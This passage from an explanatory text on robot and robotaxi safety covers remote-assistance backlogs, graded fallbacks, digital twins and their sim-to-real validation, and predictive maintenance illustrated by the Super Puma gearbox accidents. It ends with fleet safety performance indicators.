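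$$W \ge \frac{N}{C} - T = \frac{200}{60} - 0.25 \approx 3.1 \text{ hours}.$$

Each robot would work for 15 minutes and then stand still for three hours. To keep up, the maker would need 27 operators instead of two.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that handling the queue of requests poorly can make delays longer than the shortage of staff alone would. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking one another, so operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. He also suggests, while labeling it speculation, that the power cut may have disabled the wireless links, in which case more operators would not have helped.

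Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the halt looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. But Waymo's first changes included a software change that sends its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company also described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems. It declined to disclose how many cars each remote operator looks after, how long cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

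Fewer requests per car should shorten the queue, but the cars then cross more junctions without the confirmations that Waymo originally introduced as a precaution. Without the staffing figures, outsiders cannot calculate how long the next backlog would last.

Koopman's advice after the Cruise crash, to wait for a person, makes sense for collisions with pedestrians. They are rare, so waiting after each one takes up little staff time and prevents severe harm. A single dark junction is harmless, but a power cut creates so many that the cars need a way to proceed, or to get out of the road, without help.

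### Keeping a way out

Because no single state is always safe, a system can have several fallbacks, graded by the severity of the fault. Cruise ranked its cars' technical faults in five grades. A car with the mildest kind of fault finished its shift. At the next grade, it completed its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. More serious faults made it pull over, or slow down gradually while a secondary system steered it away from places such as junctions. Only a total loss of the main driving system made it stop quickly in its lane.

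Such a scheme avoids stranding a car over a small fault, but the software still has to choose the right response, and the Cruise crash became worse because the car's software chose the wrong one. When the evidence is unclear, it makes sense to prefer the response that is easiest to reverse. A car that stands still after a collision can pull over ten seconds later, but dragging a person cannot be undone. There are exceptions, such as when a car has stopped on a railway crossing.

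Another approach is to keep a recovery option open at every step, as a Simplex switch does. A robotaxi would enter a dark junction only if it could clear the junction without help. The two-legged robot would take short steps near people so that it could stop and crouch at any moment, and it would stay more than 1.7 metres from them because it can reach that far in a fall.

The same principle applies to a fleet. With the faulty update above, the two operators could keep each stop to six minutes only if no more than 21 of the 200 robots were working, because $60 \times (0.25 + 0.1) = 21$. The maker would have to park the other 179 as soon as requests began to rise. This is easy in a warehouse, but in a city the robots need somewhere to park and passable streets to get there, so parking has to start before a jam forms.

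Where neither approach works, regulators can forbid the use. Smith has long argued for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", which a level 4 car must be able to reach without a human driver. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane for help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify as level 4. In Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings call for additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size, to ensure that its operator can handle large-scale failures.

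It makes sense to judge each use of a machine by who is within reach when the power, the sensors or the radio link fails. A ban on every machine without a perfect safe state would go too far, because human drivers also block junctions in power cuts, and a two-legged robot that falls inside a fenced area damages little besides itself. But a two-legged robot that carries a patient has no acceptable state without power. A regulator has good reason to refuse that use, even if the robot has never dropped anyone, unless its maker can show that it will lower the patient safely after any single failure.

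## What can a digital twin show?

Some failures are too dangerous to stage with people nearby, such as a loss of power while a robot is carrying a patient. A maker can first simulate them on the robot's digital twin, a computer model of the robot that is regularly updated. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that simulation is good at ranking versions of a controller and can expose hazards before anyone encounters them. It is much worse at predicting how often a robot will fail, especially when failures are rare.

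### Model, shadow and twin

Engineers disagree about what "digital twin" means. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) sorted research on factories by how data move between a machine and its computer model. If people transfer the data by hand in both directions, the computer model is called a digital model. If data flow automatically from the machine to the computer but not back, it is a digital shadow. It is a digital twin only if data flow automatically both ways, and few publications at the time described such systems.

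*Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (US National Academies, 2024) gives a less strict definition. A twin mimics a system's structure, context and behaviour, takes in new data from it, makes predictions and informs decisions. Information still has to flow both ways, but a person, rather than the twin, may act on the machine.

Suppose a warehouse robot's digital twin calculates that the robot's brakes have weakened. If the twin lowers the robot's speed limit itself, it is a twin under both definitions. If a technician reads the result and changes the limit, the National Academies would still call it a twin, but Kritzinger and colleagues would call it a digital shadow. The technician takes longer but may notice that the model is wrong. A maker could let the twin tighten limits by itself but require a person's approval to loosen them.

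### One turn of the loop

A twin works in a loop of measuring, updating, predicting, comparing and acting. For the brakes of the warehouse robot, the measurement is the distance the base needs to stop. If it stops from 1.5 metres per second in 0.62 metres, its deceleration was

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 0.62} \approx 1.81 \text{ metres per second squared.}$$

The twin's previous estimate $\hat{a}$ was 2. One stop on a dusty floor proves little, so the twin moves its estimate only part of the way towards the new value:

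$$\hat{a}_{\text{new}} = \hat{a} + K(a - \hat{a}).$$

With $K = 0.2$, the estimate falls to 1.96. The twin now predicts that the next stop from full speed will take 0.57 metres and compares this with the measured distance when the stop happens.

At its current top speed, the base can stop within the required 0.6 metres only if its deceleration is at least 1.875 metres per second squared. If the estimated deceleration drops below that, the twin lowers the top speed. For a robot with worn brakes and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the new limit would be 1.34 metres per second, which brings the stopping distance back to 0.6 metres.

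A higher $K$ detects weakened brakes sooner but makes the estimate more sensitive to a single unusual stop. If the brakes suddenly weaken to 1.5, the estimate falls below 1.875 after two stops with $K = 0.2$ and after six with $K = 0.05$. But with $K = 0.2$, a single stop at 1.3 on a wet patch would slow a robot whose brakes are fine.

### Updates, near misses and unexplained motion

Before releasing the monthly update, the maker can run the new VLA on the twins of all 200 robots, including those with worn brakes. Fifty tasks per twin make 10,000 tasks, which would take one real robot two weeks working day and night. Real tests also need people to supervise them and reset the scene. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenVLA in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work. The simulated tasks could reveal that the new version puts crates too close to the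 edge of a shelf, a fault that no rule in the robot's monitor covers. The maker still has to decide how much evidence is enough to release the update.

A twin can also replay a near miss with variations. Suppose that the base was moving at full speed when it detected a person 3 metres away, walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. Braking began after 0.3 seconds, and the base stopped with 31 centimetres to spare. The gap formula used for the fallback controller gives the following results for slightly different conditions:

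| Change to the recorded event | Gap needed | Outcome with a gap of 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 m | The base stops in time |
| Braking begins 0.1 s later | 3.0 m | The base stops just as they meet |
| The person walks at 2 m/s | 3.1 m | The base hits the person at 0.1 m/s |
| Worn brakes (1.5 m/s²) | 3.3 m | The base hits the person at 0.2 m/s |
| All three changes | 4.2 m | The base hits the person at 0.7 m/s |

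Nobody was hurt, but the event was therefore within a tenth of a second of contact. A formula is enough to calculate that margin in this simple case, but a twin can also calculate it for a loaded robot turning on a slope.

The twin's third use is to flag motion that it did not predict. Addington (2026), in *From IT Security to Reality Risk*, defines drift as the distance between the state that the model predicted and the one that followed:

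$$D(t) = \lVert S_{t+1} - \hat{S}_{t+1} \rVert.$$

In this scheme, drift is the gap between what the twin predicts and what the real system does. A large gap triggers a safety stop, and the model may change only when drift exceeds a threshold and a person approves the update. Addington writes about supply chains and tried the approval rules only in a toy simulation, but the definition of drift also suits a robot. If the twin predicts that the robot's base will stop in 0.56 metres and it takes 0.75, the drift is 19 centimetres. Either the robot has deteriorated or the model was wrong, so somebody has to inspect the brakes.

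A twin that updates itself can keep this alarm from detecting slow wear. If every stop reduces the deceleration by 0.001 and $K = 0.2$, the estimate lags the true value by only 0.005, and the predicted and measured distances differ by less than 3 millimetres. After 500 stops, the deceleration has fallen from 2 to 1.5 without setting off the alarm. The maker can detect this wear by also comparing the current estimate with the value in the safety case.

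### Does simulated success predict real success?

All these uses depend on how well simulation predicts a real robot's behaviour. Researchers have tested this mostly with simulators of a type of robot in a particular scene. These simulators are not twins under either definition, because they are not updated with data from an individual machine, but they have the same gap between simulation and reality.

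A physics simulator calculates motion from equations and needs a three-dimensional model of every object. A learned world model is a neural network that takes the current camera images and the robot's next actions and generates the images that would follow. The VLA receives the generated images in place of camera images and outputs the next actions, and the cycle repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a simulator built from Veo 2, a model that generates video from text. The researchers trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that it could generate the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. They ran eight versions of a VLA in the simulator on five tasks, such as putting a brown bar into a lunch bag, across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each eight-second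 video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers repeated the comparison on real robots, and the whole study took more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

The researchers also used an image editor to add soft toys, a coloured cloth as a new background, or an unfamiliar object to handle. For the best version of the VLA, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation $r$ between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means they show no such trend. But with only a handful of points, chance alone would produce a correlation this high more than one time in twenty.

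The most useful part of the study for safety was a search for dangerous behaviour in generated scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. Choromanski and colleagues rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. A maker can check any hazard found this way on a real machine, so the simulator can help without being very accurate. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the simulator may have failed to reproduce a hazard.

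Other researchers have compared success rates in a similar way. *PlayWorld* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026) describe learned world models, and the model in *Physical Canvas* also predicts touch. *WorldComposer* (2026), *DREAM* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) describe simulations that reconstruct real scenes.

| Study | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
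| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 simulated runs per controller | 0.88 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 controllers, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 controllers, 4 tasks, 3 batches of 20 scenes | 0.89 |
| *WorldComposer* | 4 controllers, 3 tasks | 0.91 |
| *DREAM* | 3 controllers, 2 tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *X2Real* | 1 controller, several tasks | 0.74 |

Some of these high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each of the two figures from *DREAM* was calculated from three points, and with three points, two unrelated variables would reach a correlation of 0.98 by chance about 6% of the time. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received the actions that the controllers had chosen in the real sessions, so the controllers never reacted to generated images. A language model, GPT-5, then judged success from the videos. *WorldFailBench*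 (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the controller acts on the generated images and the researchers compare how and when it fails in each environment.

A simulated robot can also score similarly to the real one but behave differently. In one task from *X2Real*, the robot had to place a bowl and then a spoon. It succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, but the simulated one needed ten attempts. Ten attempts near a person's hand carry more risk than one, though a maker interested only in finished tasks might accept the difference.

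### Right order, wrong level

A simulator's success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. A simulator that halved every real success rate would have a correlation of exactly 1. In *DREAM*, the simulator ranked all the controllers correctly, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success for nearly every one.

Other simulators are too optimistic. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared four types of controller on four tasks and found slightly higher scores in the simulator than in reality. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both world models it compared made tasks easier than in reality, though it used only five real runs per task and controller. A maker therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to measure each simulator's bias with real trials.

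A digital twin that wrongly predicts success is more dangerous than one that wrongly predicts failure, because it can hide a failure. *MiraBench* (2026) altered scenes so that the task should fail and checked whether world models still showed success. One model did so in 60% of clips, another in 38% and a third in none. Each model was tested on about 30 clips, so the third model's true rate could still be 10%.

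Realistic pictures are a poor guide to which simulator to trust. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested seven video world models against real recordings of eight tasks. Their data included 324,000 short generated segments, chained in groups of 20 to 30 to form complete episodes. Faithfulness to the robot's actions over a whole episode mattered more than short-term realism. Small errors build up quickly in such chains. If each segment independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, 22% of 25-segment episodes contain an error.

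### What a simulated trial is worth

A maker can combine many simulated runs with a few real ones. Suppose it tests the warehouse robot on 100 real tasks and simulates the same 100. The real robot succeeds in 80 and the simulated one in 75. The maker then simulates 10,000 more tasks of the same kind, and the simulated robot succeeds in 72% of them. The first 100 tasks were slightly easier than average in simulation, so 80% is probably a slight overestimate of the real robot's success rate.

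Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, calculate the correction with control variates, a standard statistical method:

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{F} - \beta\,(\bar{G}_{\text{paired}} - \bar{G}_{\text{extra}}).$$

Here $\bar{F}$ is the real success rate, and the two values of $\bar{G}$ are the simulated success rates on the paired and the extra tasks. The weight $\beta$ is larger when real and simulated outcomes agree more closely. If the robot succeeded in both reality and simulation on 74 of the 100 tasks, $\beta$ is 0.74, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 0.74 × 3, or about 78%.

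The correction also makes the estimate more precise. With $n$ paired trials, $k$ extra simulated runs and a correlation $r$ between the paired outcomes, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,r^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single real outcome. If $k$ is very large, simulation reduces the variance by the factor $1 - r^2$. At $r = 0.8$ the factor is 0.36, so 100 real trials are worth 100/0.36, or about 278.

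| Correlation between paired outcomes | Worth of 100 real trials with 100 extra simulated runs | With 1,000 | With an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 182 | 557 | 1,026 |
| 0.8 | 147 | 239 | 278 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.07 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a million simulated runs add no more information than 33 real trials, so improving the simulator helps far more than using a faster computer to run more simulations.

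This formula requires the correlation between individual real and simulated outcomes for the one controller under test. The correlations between controllers reported above cannot be used because they compare average success rates, usually of different controllers. A simulator may correctly show that version A is better than version B without predicting which crates version B will drop.

The few measurements of this second kind of correlation vary widely. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, in reality and in a physics simulator. The correlation was 0.72 for a controller trained on a single task and 0.59 for a version of π0 that started from four different object positions. Without the hardest position, the π0 correlation fell to about −0.05.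 The simulator had reproduced the difficulty of that position but could not predict the smaller differences that remained.

In practice, the savings are also smaller than the formula suggests. With a correlation of 0.72, 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated runs, the formula implies that a tester could skip almost half of the real trials. Badithela and colleagues saved only a little over 25%, because they used a more cautious method whose confidence intervals are valid even for small samples. They warn that when there are few real trials, intervals from control variates can miss the true value more often than stated. At a correlation of 0.59 they saved about 20%, and at −0.05 they saved nothing.

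Luo and colleagues found a similar spread in the correlation between simulated and real results. For the distance between a self-driving car and the nearest vehicle at junctions, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 real events combined with 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real events. Their simulator reconstructed recorded drives, which probably made close agreement easier. For a four-legged robot's error in following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs added almost no information. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only 6%, partly because fitting the correction used 50 of the 200 paired trials.

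### Contact, friction and people

Contact is particularly hard to simulate. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that small errors in geometry or force can change the outcome of grasping, inserting or assembling. Suppose the warehouse robot holds a 10-kilogram crate between two fingers, each pressing with 110 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the fingers can support 110 newtons, and the crate weighs 98 newtons. If shiny film lowers the coefficient to 0.4, they can support only 88 newtons and the crate slips, but a twin that still assumes 0.5 would predict a secure grip every time.

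Better training can reduce such errors. In *Physical Canvas*, researchers trained a world model to predict the physical state of the scene as well as images and touch. The average correlation with real success rose from 0.60 to 0.89, mainly through gains on tasks with test tubes and blocks. Choromanski and colleagues still list contact with small objects as a weakness of the Veo simulator. In one of its videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

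People are harder to simulate than crates because they react. In the replayed near miss, the person keeps walking at a constant speed whatever the robot does. A real person might step aside, freeze or reach out to stop the robot. Luo and colleagues measured how much reactions matter by comparing a driving simulation in which road users followed fixed paths with one in which they responded. They looked at how often a collision was less than a second away at junctions, and the correlation between the two simulations was only about 0.43. A replay with fixed paths can therefore give a poor estimate of danger even if it models the car perfectly.

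### Beyond the data

Nobody can measure a simulator's accuracy in conditions for which there are no real data. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* used test layouts from the same range as the simulator's training data, so its results provide little evidence about unfamiliar layouts. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checks agreement with reality on a single task, because rebuilding the other scenes accurately would have been very difficult. The simulator's own confidence is not a reliable substitute for checks against real data, because generative models can be confident even far from their training data (*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, 2026).

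An accurate twin can also stop matching its machine. The National Academies name several causes, including changes in the machine's condition, new sensors and updates to the model itself, and conclude that validation may have to continue throughout the twin's life. The braking estimate above adapts to wear only because the maker allowed in advance for deceleration to change. If a technician fits a heavier gripper and nobody enters it in the model, the twin may model the longer stops as brake wear, and its predictions of when the robot could tip over will be wrong. Repeating some paired trials after each repair or update would reveal the mismatch.

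A maker that tries hundreds of versions of a controller on the twin and releases the one with the highest score may pick one that scores well because of the twin's mistakes. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* calls such exploitation the most stringent test of a simulator, because it can reveal errors that ordinary validation misses. The maker should therefore test the chosen version in real trials that were not used to select it.

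A simulation's predictions are hardest to validate for rare failures. Luo and colleagues state that their method concerns average performance and that safety also requires measuring extreme cases. If the warehouse robot fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs, 100 real trials have a 90% chance of containing no failure. The maker then cannot calculate $r$, because it has no real failures to compare with the simulated ones. It would need about 30,000 real runs to collect 30 failures. If a dangerous failure happens once in a million hours, collecting 30 would take 30 million hours of real operation, far more than the 3 million failure-free hours that the simulation was supposed to replace.

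## What can predictive maintenance prevent?

Rare failures are hard to simulate, but many mechanical ones develop slowly, and sensors can detect signs of them before a part breaks. Predictive maintenance works only if those signs appear early enough, the checks detect them and somebody acts on the result. Helicopter operators have long used such checks to prevent gearbox failures in flight, and their accident reports show what happens when one of these conditions is not met.

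### From signal to service order

An electric motor turns the warehouse robot's shoulder joint through a gearbox. As the gearbox wears, friction usually rises, so the motor draws more current for the same movement and the housing gets warmer. A damaged tooth or bearing causes vibration at a frequency that depends on the part's speed and geometry, which helps an engineer locate the damage. Wear also opens gaps between the gear teeth, so the joint can move slightly while the motor stands still. The robot can measure this play if it has one angle sensor on the motor and another on the joint.

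All these signals also change for harmless reasons. A heavy crate or thick grease on a cold morning raises the current. Software therefore combines or corrects the signals to produce a health indicator, a number that should depend almost entirely on wear. For the shoulder, the indicator could be the joint play measured every night while the robot repeats a fixed test movement with an empty gripper.

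Suppose that the play is now 0.20 degrees, that it grows by 0.10 degrees per 1,000 hours of work, and that the maker's limit is 0.50. The remaining useful life is the time left until the indicator $h$ reaches its limit. If $r$ is the rate of growth,

$$\text{RUL} = \frac{h_{\text{limit}} - h_{\text{now}}}{r} = \frac{0.50 - 0.20}{0.10/1{,}000} = 3{,}000 \text{ hours}.$$

The rate is an estimate. If it could be as low as 0.075 or as high as 0.15, the joint has between 2,000 and 4,000 hours left. A maker that scheduled the repair for hour 3,000 would be too late for about half of such joints, assuming the estimate is as likely to be too long as too short. A service order for hour 2,000, a little under three months away if the robot works day and night, makes more sense, even though some gearboxes would have lasted longer.

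The formula also assumes that wear continues at a steady rate, but cracks tend to grow faster as they get larger. Suppose a gearbox's vibration indicator starts at 1, doubles every 50 hours and has a limit of 16. After 50 hours it reads 2, and a straight line through the two readings predicts that it will reach the limit in another 700 hours, although it will actually get there in 150.

### The warning interval

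The warning interval is the time between the first sign that a check could detect and the failure. It determines how often somebody has to check. If signs appear 200 hours before a gearbox fails and checks come every 100 hours, two checks fall within the interval. If each catches 90% of developing faults and their misses are independent, the two together miss 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1).

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that 5% of failures never give a sign that the sensor can detect, and that the checks do better on the rest, so that each still catches 90% overall:

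| Signs appear before failure | Interval between checks | Failures missed if misses are independent | Failures missed if 5% give no detectable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 50 hours | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 200 hours | 100 hours | 1% | 5.3% |
| 200 hours | 250 hours | 28% | 28% |
| 20 hours | 100 hours | 82% | 82% |

More frequent checks help catch failures that develop between checks. They do almost nothing about the 5%, which need a different sensor or design.

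A delay after the alarm also uses up part of the interval. In the example with two checks, the second comes within the last 100 hours before the failure. If the robot keeps working for 50 hours while it waits for a technician, half of those second checks come too late, and the share of failures that are not prevented rises from 1% to 5.5%. Taking the robot out of service at once avoids this, but a maker will be reluctant to do that if many alarms are false.

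### What helicopter monitors recorded

A helicopter's main gearbox carries the engines' power to the rotor. In two versions of the Super Puma, a helicopter that oil companies used to fly workers to offshore platforms, the gearbox's second stage has eight planet gears, and if any one of them fractures, the rotor can tear off. Two kinds of monitoring were meant to prevent this. Magnetic chip detectors collect steel particles from the oil, because a worn bearing surface usually flakes, or "spalls", before it fails. A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) calculates indicators from the gearbox's vibration, and ground staff download them after flights.

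On 1 April 2009, the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL lost its rotor off Scotland, and all 16 people on board died. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in a planet gear. Eight days before the accident, the helicopter's health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) had recorded 667 chip warnings, but the operator's ground station did not display them because the system had not closed its data card properly. The investigators could not explain the number of warnings and did not rule out a recording fault. Seven days before the accident, HUMS recorded another 170 warnings, and technicians found a metal particle on the detector.

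This was the only clear sign of the damage, and it came 36 flying hours before the crash. The operator and the manufacturer discussed it by telephone and email instead of using the established reporting procedure. The manufacturer's staff thought the operator had found several small particles in a different part of the gearbox. Nobody opened the gearbox, and the helicopter returned to service with extra monitoring, which found nothing more before the day of the accident.

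The vibration indicators showed nothing unusual. The manufacturer's specialists later calculated more indicators from the raw data and found two rising trends, but concluded that they would not have recommended maintenance even with these. On the last flight, the system took its final reading from the planet gear bearings 39 minutes before the gearbox failed. Chip warnings began again three minutes before the failure, but this version of the helicopter did not show them to the pilots.

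There was much more notice before an earlier accident, the loss of a related helicopter in 1980 after a planet gear also failed. Jarvis and Sleight report that the gearbox had shed large amounts of metal for weeks. The operator was having the oil analysed, but ran the programme in a way that produced no meaningful results. A later evaluation of the same samples showed that they could have given a timely warning.

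### The gearbox that gave no warning

On 29 April 2016, the Super Puma LN-OJF lost its rotor near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people on board died. The Accident Investigation Board Norway found that a planet gear had again broken from fatigue (*Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway*, 2018). The manufacturer had taken the gear stage apart and inspected it 260 flight hours before the accident, and technicians had since examined the chip detectors six times, most recently about 15 flight hours before the crash. This time nobody had misunderstood a particle, because the technicians found none. The vibration data contained no abnormal trend either.

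If the crack was detectable throughout and each inspection had an independent 90% chance of catching it, all six would miss it only once in a million times. But the inspections shared a weakness. The crack grew mostly beneath the surface and released about 28 square millimetres of flakes before the final break-up. The limit for removing the gearbox was 50 square millimetres of accumulated debris or a single particle of 2 square millimetres. In a test that the manufacturer began after the 2009 accident, the chip detection system caught only 12% of the particles from this part of the gearbox, so one would expect it to collect about 3 of the 28 square millimetres.

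The designers had assumed that a damaged bearing would shed enough metal to be detected, and service experience seemed to support this. AIBN counts 29 cases of spalling on these gears between 2001 and 2016, and reports that chip detectors usually caught spalling in gearboxes. Monitoring probably prevented some failures. But the recorded faults were ones that shed metal, so they could not show how often a gear might crack without shedding much.

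The manufacturer could have learned more from the parts it removed. Fewer than 10% of the planet gears reached their intended operating time, because technicians rejected the others for dents, corrosion or pitting. As far as AIBN could establish, the manufacturer did not cut open any of the scrapped gears between the two accidents, so nobody knows whether any had similar hidden cracks. A robot maker that replaces gearboxes early will face the same shortage of failure data. Dismantling a sample of the removed gearboxes would help it check its alarms and its estimates of remaining life.

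### Better detectors or a different gearbox?

After the 2009 accident, the manufacturer and the European regulator removed a ring of magnets that had kept particles from reaching one of the detectors, and they tightened the inspection rules. They considered these changes adequate. After the 2016 accident, they withdrew the make of planet gear bearing involved in both accidents, shortened the permitted life of the remaining gears and introduced a new magnetic plug that catches about 50% of particles. Technicians had to check the plug at least every 10 flight hours.

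The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also changed its certification rules. EASA's *Rotorcraft chip detection system* explains that the agency had often accepted chip detectors as a safeguard against catastrophic failures, although no explicit rule required manufacturers to show that the detectors worked. A 2021 amendment added that requirement. The guidance allows manufacturers to test with 60 milligrams of particles if they cannot justify another amount. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2021/016/R* (2021) argues that more effective detectors could have prevented many catastrophic accidents.

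AIBN is less confident about LN-OJF. It accepts that the new plug might have prevented the accident but doesn't guarantee it, because the gear may release too little metal or release it too late. At a capture rate of 50%, the plug would have collected about 14 of the 28 square millimetres, well below the old limit for accumulated debris. AIBN therefore recommended a design rule that no failure of a part inside the gearbox may be catastrophic. Under this rule, if one gear breaks, others would have to carry the load until somebody discovers the damage.

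The manufacturer's own calculation supports this caution. It estimated that 4.3 undetected fatigue failures would occur per billion flight hours with the new measures in place. AIBN objected that this estimate relied partly on experience with an older version whose gearbox had nine planet gears and wore differently. Without those data, the estimate rises to 28 per billion.

Vibration monitoring has a related limitation. If a manufacturer seeks certification for a vibration monitoring system, EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Large Rotorcraft (CS-29)* (2022) require reliable early detection of "the identified failure modes being monitored". Nobody had anticipated the failure mode in LN-OJF, a subsurface crack. EASA (2026) has since added a 2024 decision on better vibration monitoring to the published rules, partly in response to another helicopter accident in the North Sea. Better monitoring could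 detect more of the failures engineers know to look for, but AIBN's proposal would also protect against an unforeseen fracture.

This argument is a reason to fit the warehouse robot with a brake that holds the arm even if the shoulder gearbox breaks. The maker could then use predictive maintenance to avoid breakdowns and reduce how often the brake is needed, without relying on maintenance to prevent the arm from dropping a crate on someone's foot.

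### A worn joint and a learned controller

Wear can make a robot with a learned controller unreliable long before any part breaks. A VLA trained on data from arms in good condition learns how those arms respond to its commands. A worn arm responds differently, so wear causes distribution shift even when the warehouse, the crates and the software stay the same.

With 0.20 degrees of play in the shoulder and the gripper 0.8 metres away, the gripper can move 2.8 millimetres while the motor stands still. If the VLA reverses the arm's direction to correct its position by 3 millimetres, the motor must first take up the slack, and the gripper moves only 0.2 millimetres. This much wear may be acceptable for a conventional gearbox, but a VLA sliding a crate into a narrow gap could jam the crate or need several attempts.

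The VLA can detect some of this error in the next camera image and correct it, but it cannot change a chunk of actions that the robot is already carrying out. A model that keeps no history also cannot infer from its earlier attempts that the joint is loose. The maker has to measure how much wear a particular VLA tolerates, for example by running the same tasks on arms with new and worn gearboxes.

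Those tests may lead to a stricter limit than the one for the gearbox alone. If the robot starts to misplace crates at 0.30 degrees of play instead of 0.50, the shoulder's remaining useful life is 1,000 hours, not 3,000. The limit may also change with each monthly update, because a new version of the VLA can be more or less sensitive to play.

An update can also distort the health indicator. If the new VLA moves the arm faster, motor current and vibration rise even though no part has worn. A VLA that has learned to compensate for a loose joint hides wear, because its success rate stays high while the gearbox deteriorates. The nightly test movement avoids both problems if a conventional controller performs it the same way after every update.

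### Healthy parts, wrong decisions

Predictive maintenance addresses only deterioration. Measuring brake wear or motor current would not have prevented the Cruise car described earlier from dragging the pedestrian, because the error was in its software. Likewise, the warehouse robot could place a crate too close to the edge of a shelf even if all its joints were in perfect condition. Monitors that detect failing tasks may catch some of these errors, but servicing the machine cannot correct them.

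The health indicator can also miss design errors. If the maker fitted brakes that were too weak, an indicator that compares each robot with its condition when new would show no deterioration. Comparing measured stops with a digital twin's predictions would not help either if the twin's model included the same weak brakes. Somebody has to measure the stopping distance and compare it with the safety requirement before the robot goes to work.

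## What does watching a fleet in service reveal?

Design errors that servicing cannot correct may still show up in the combined records of many robots. A fault that one robot would show once in eleven years of continuous work turns up about every three weeks in a fleet of 200. But fleet monitoring reveals such faults only after they have caused an incident, and often many. In the best-documented case, involving driverless cars and school buses, the first public evidence came from outside the company.

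### Indicators tied to the safety case

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, asks developers to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a claim in the safety case to a measurement and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds and the developer has to find out why, even if nobody has been harmed. The number of crates delivered would not qualify as an indicator, because no value of it would contradict a claim about safety.

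The maker of the warehouse robot might use these:

| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The base stops within 0.6 metres from full speed | Stopping distance | Any longer stop |
| The lidar misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | People whom the warehouse's own cameras recorded and the robot did not | More than 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| The robot seldom has to brake hard for people | Hard stops with somebody nearby | More than 5 per 1,000 hours |
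| People rarely enter the aisles reserved for robots | Entries into those aisles | More than 2 a day |

Checking the lidar requires separate cameras because a robot can't log a person it didn't detect. Counting how often workers enter reserved aisles tests an assumption about their behavior. If they start using those aisles as a shortcut, part of the safety case fails even though the robot hasn't changed.

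Injury counts are lagging indicators, since they rise only after people get hurt. Hard stops and near misses are leading indicators. They are much more common than injuries and can give earlier warning, but only if they rise and fall with the danger. For example, an update could make robots brake more gently but no earlier. Hard stops would then fall while the gaps between robots and people shrank, and the maker would notice the shrinking gaps only if it also recorded the smallest gap in each encounter.

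### How long a doubled rate stays hidden

Suppose that robots in a fleet have so far injured one person per 100,000 hours of work, and that a change doubles this rate. The count in any period varies by chance, so the maker needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of noticing a doubling. That takes about 900,000 hours. The maker then expects 9 incidents at the old rate and 18 at the new one, and raises the alarm if the count $N$ reaches 15:

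$$P(N \ge 15 \mid \text{mean } 9) \approx 0.04, \qquad P(N \ge 15 \mid \text{mean } 18) \approx 0.79.$$

The same calculation applies to hard stops, but at 5 per 1,000 hours the maker expects 9 of them in only 1,800 hours.

| Fleet | Time to notice that injuries have doubled | Time to notice that hard stops have doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 robots, 4,000 hours a year each | 2 years and 3 months | Under 2 days |
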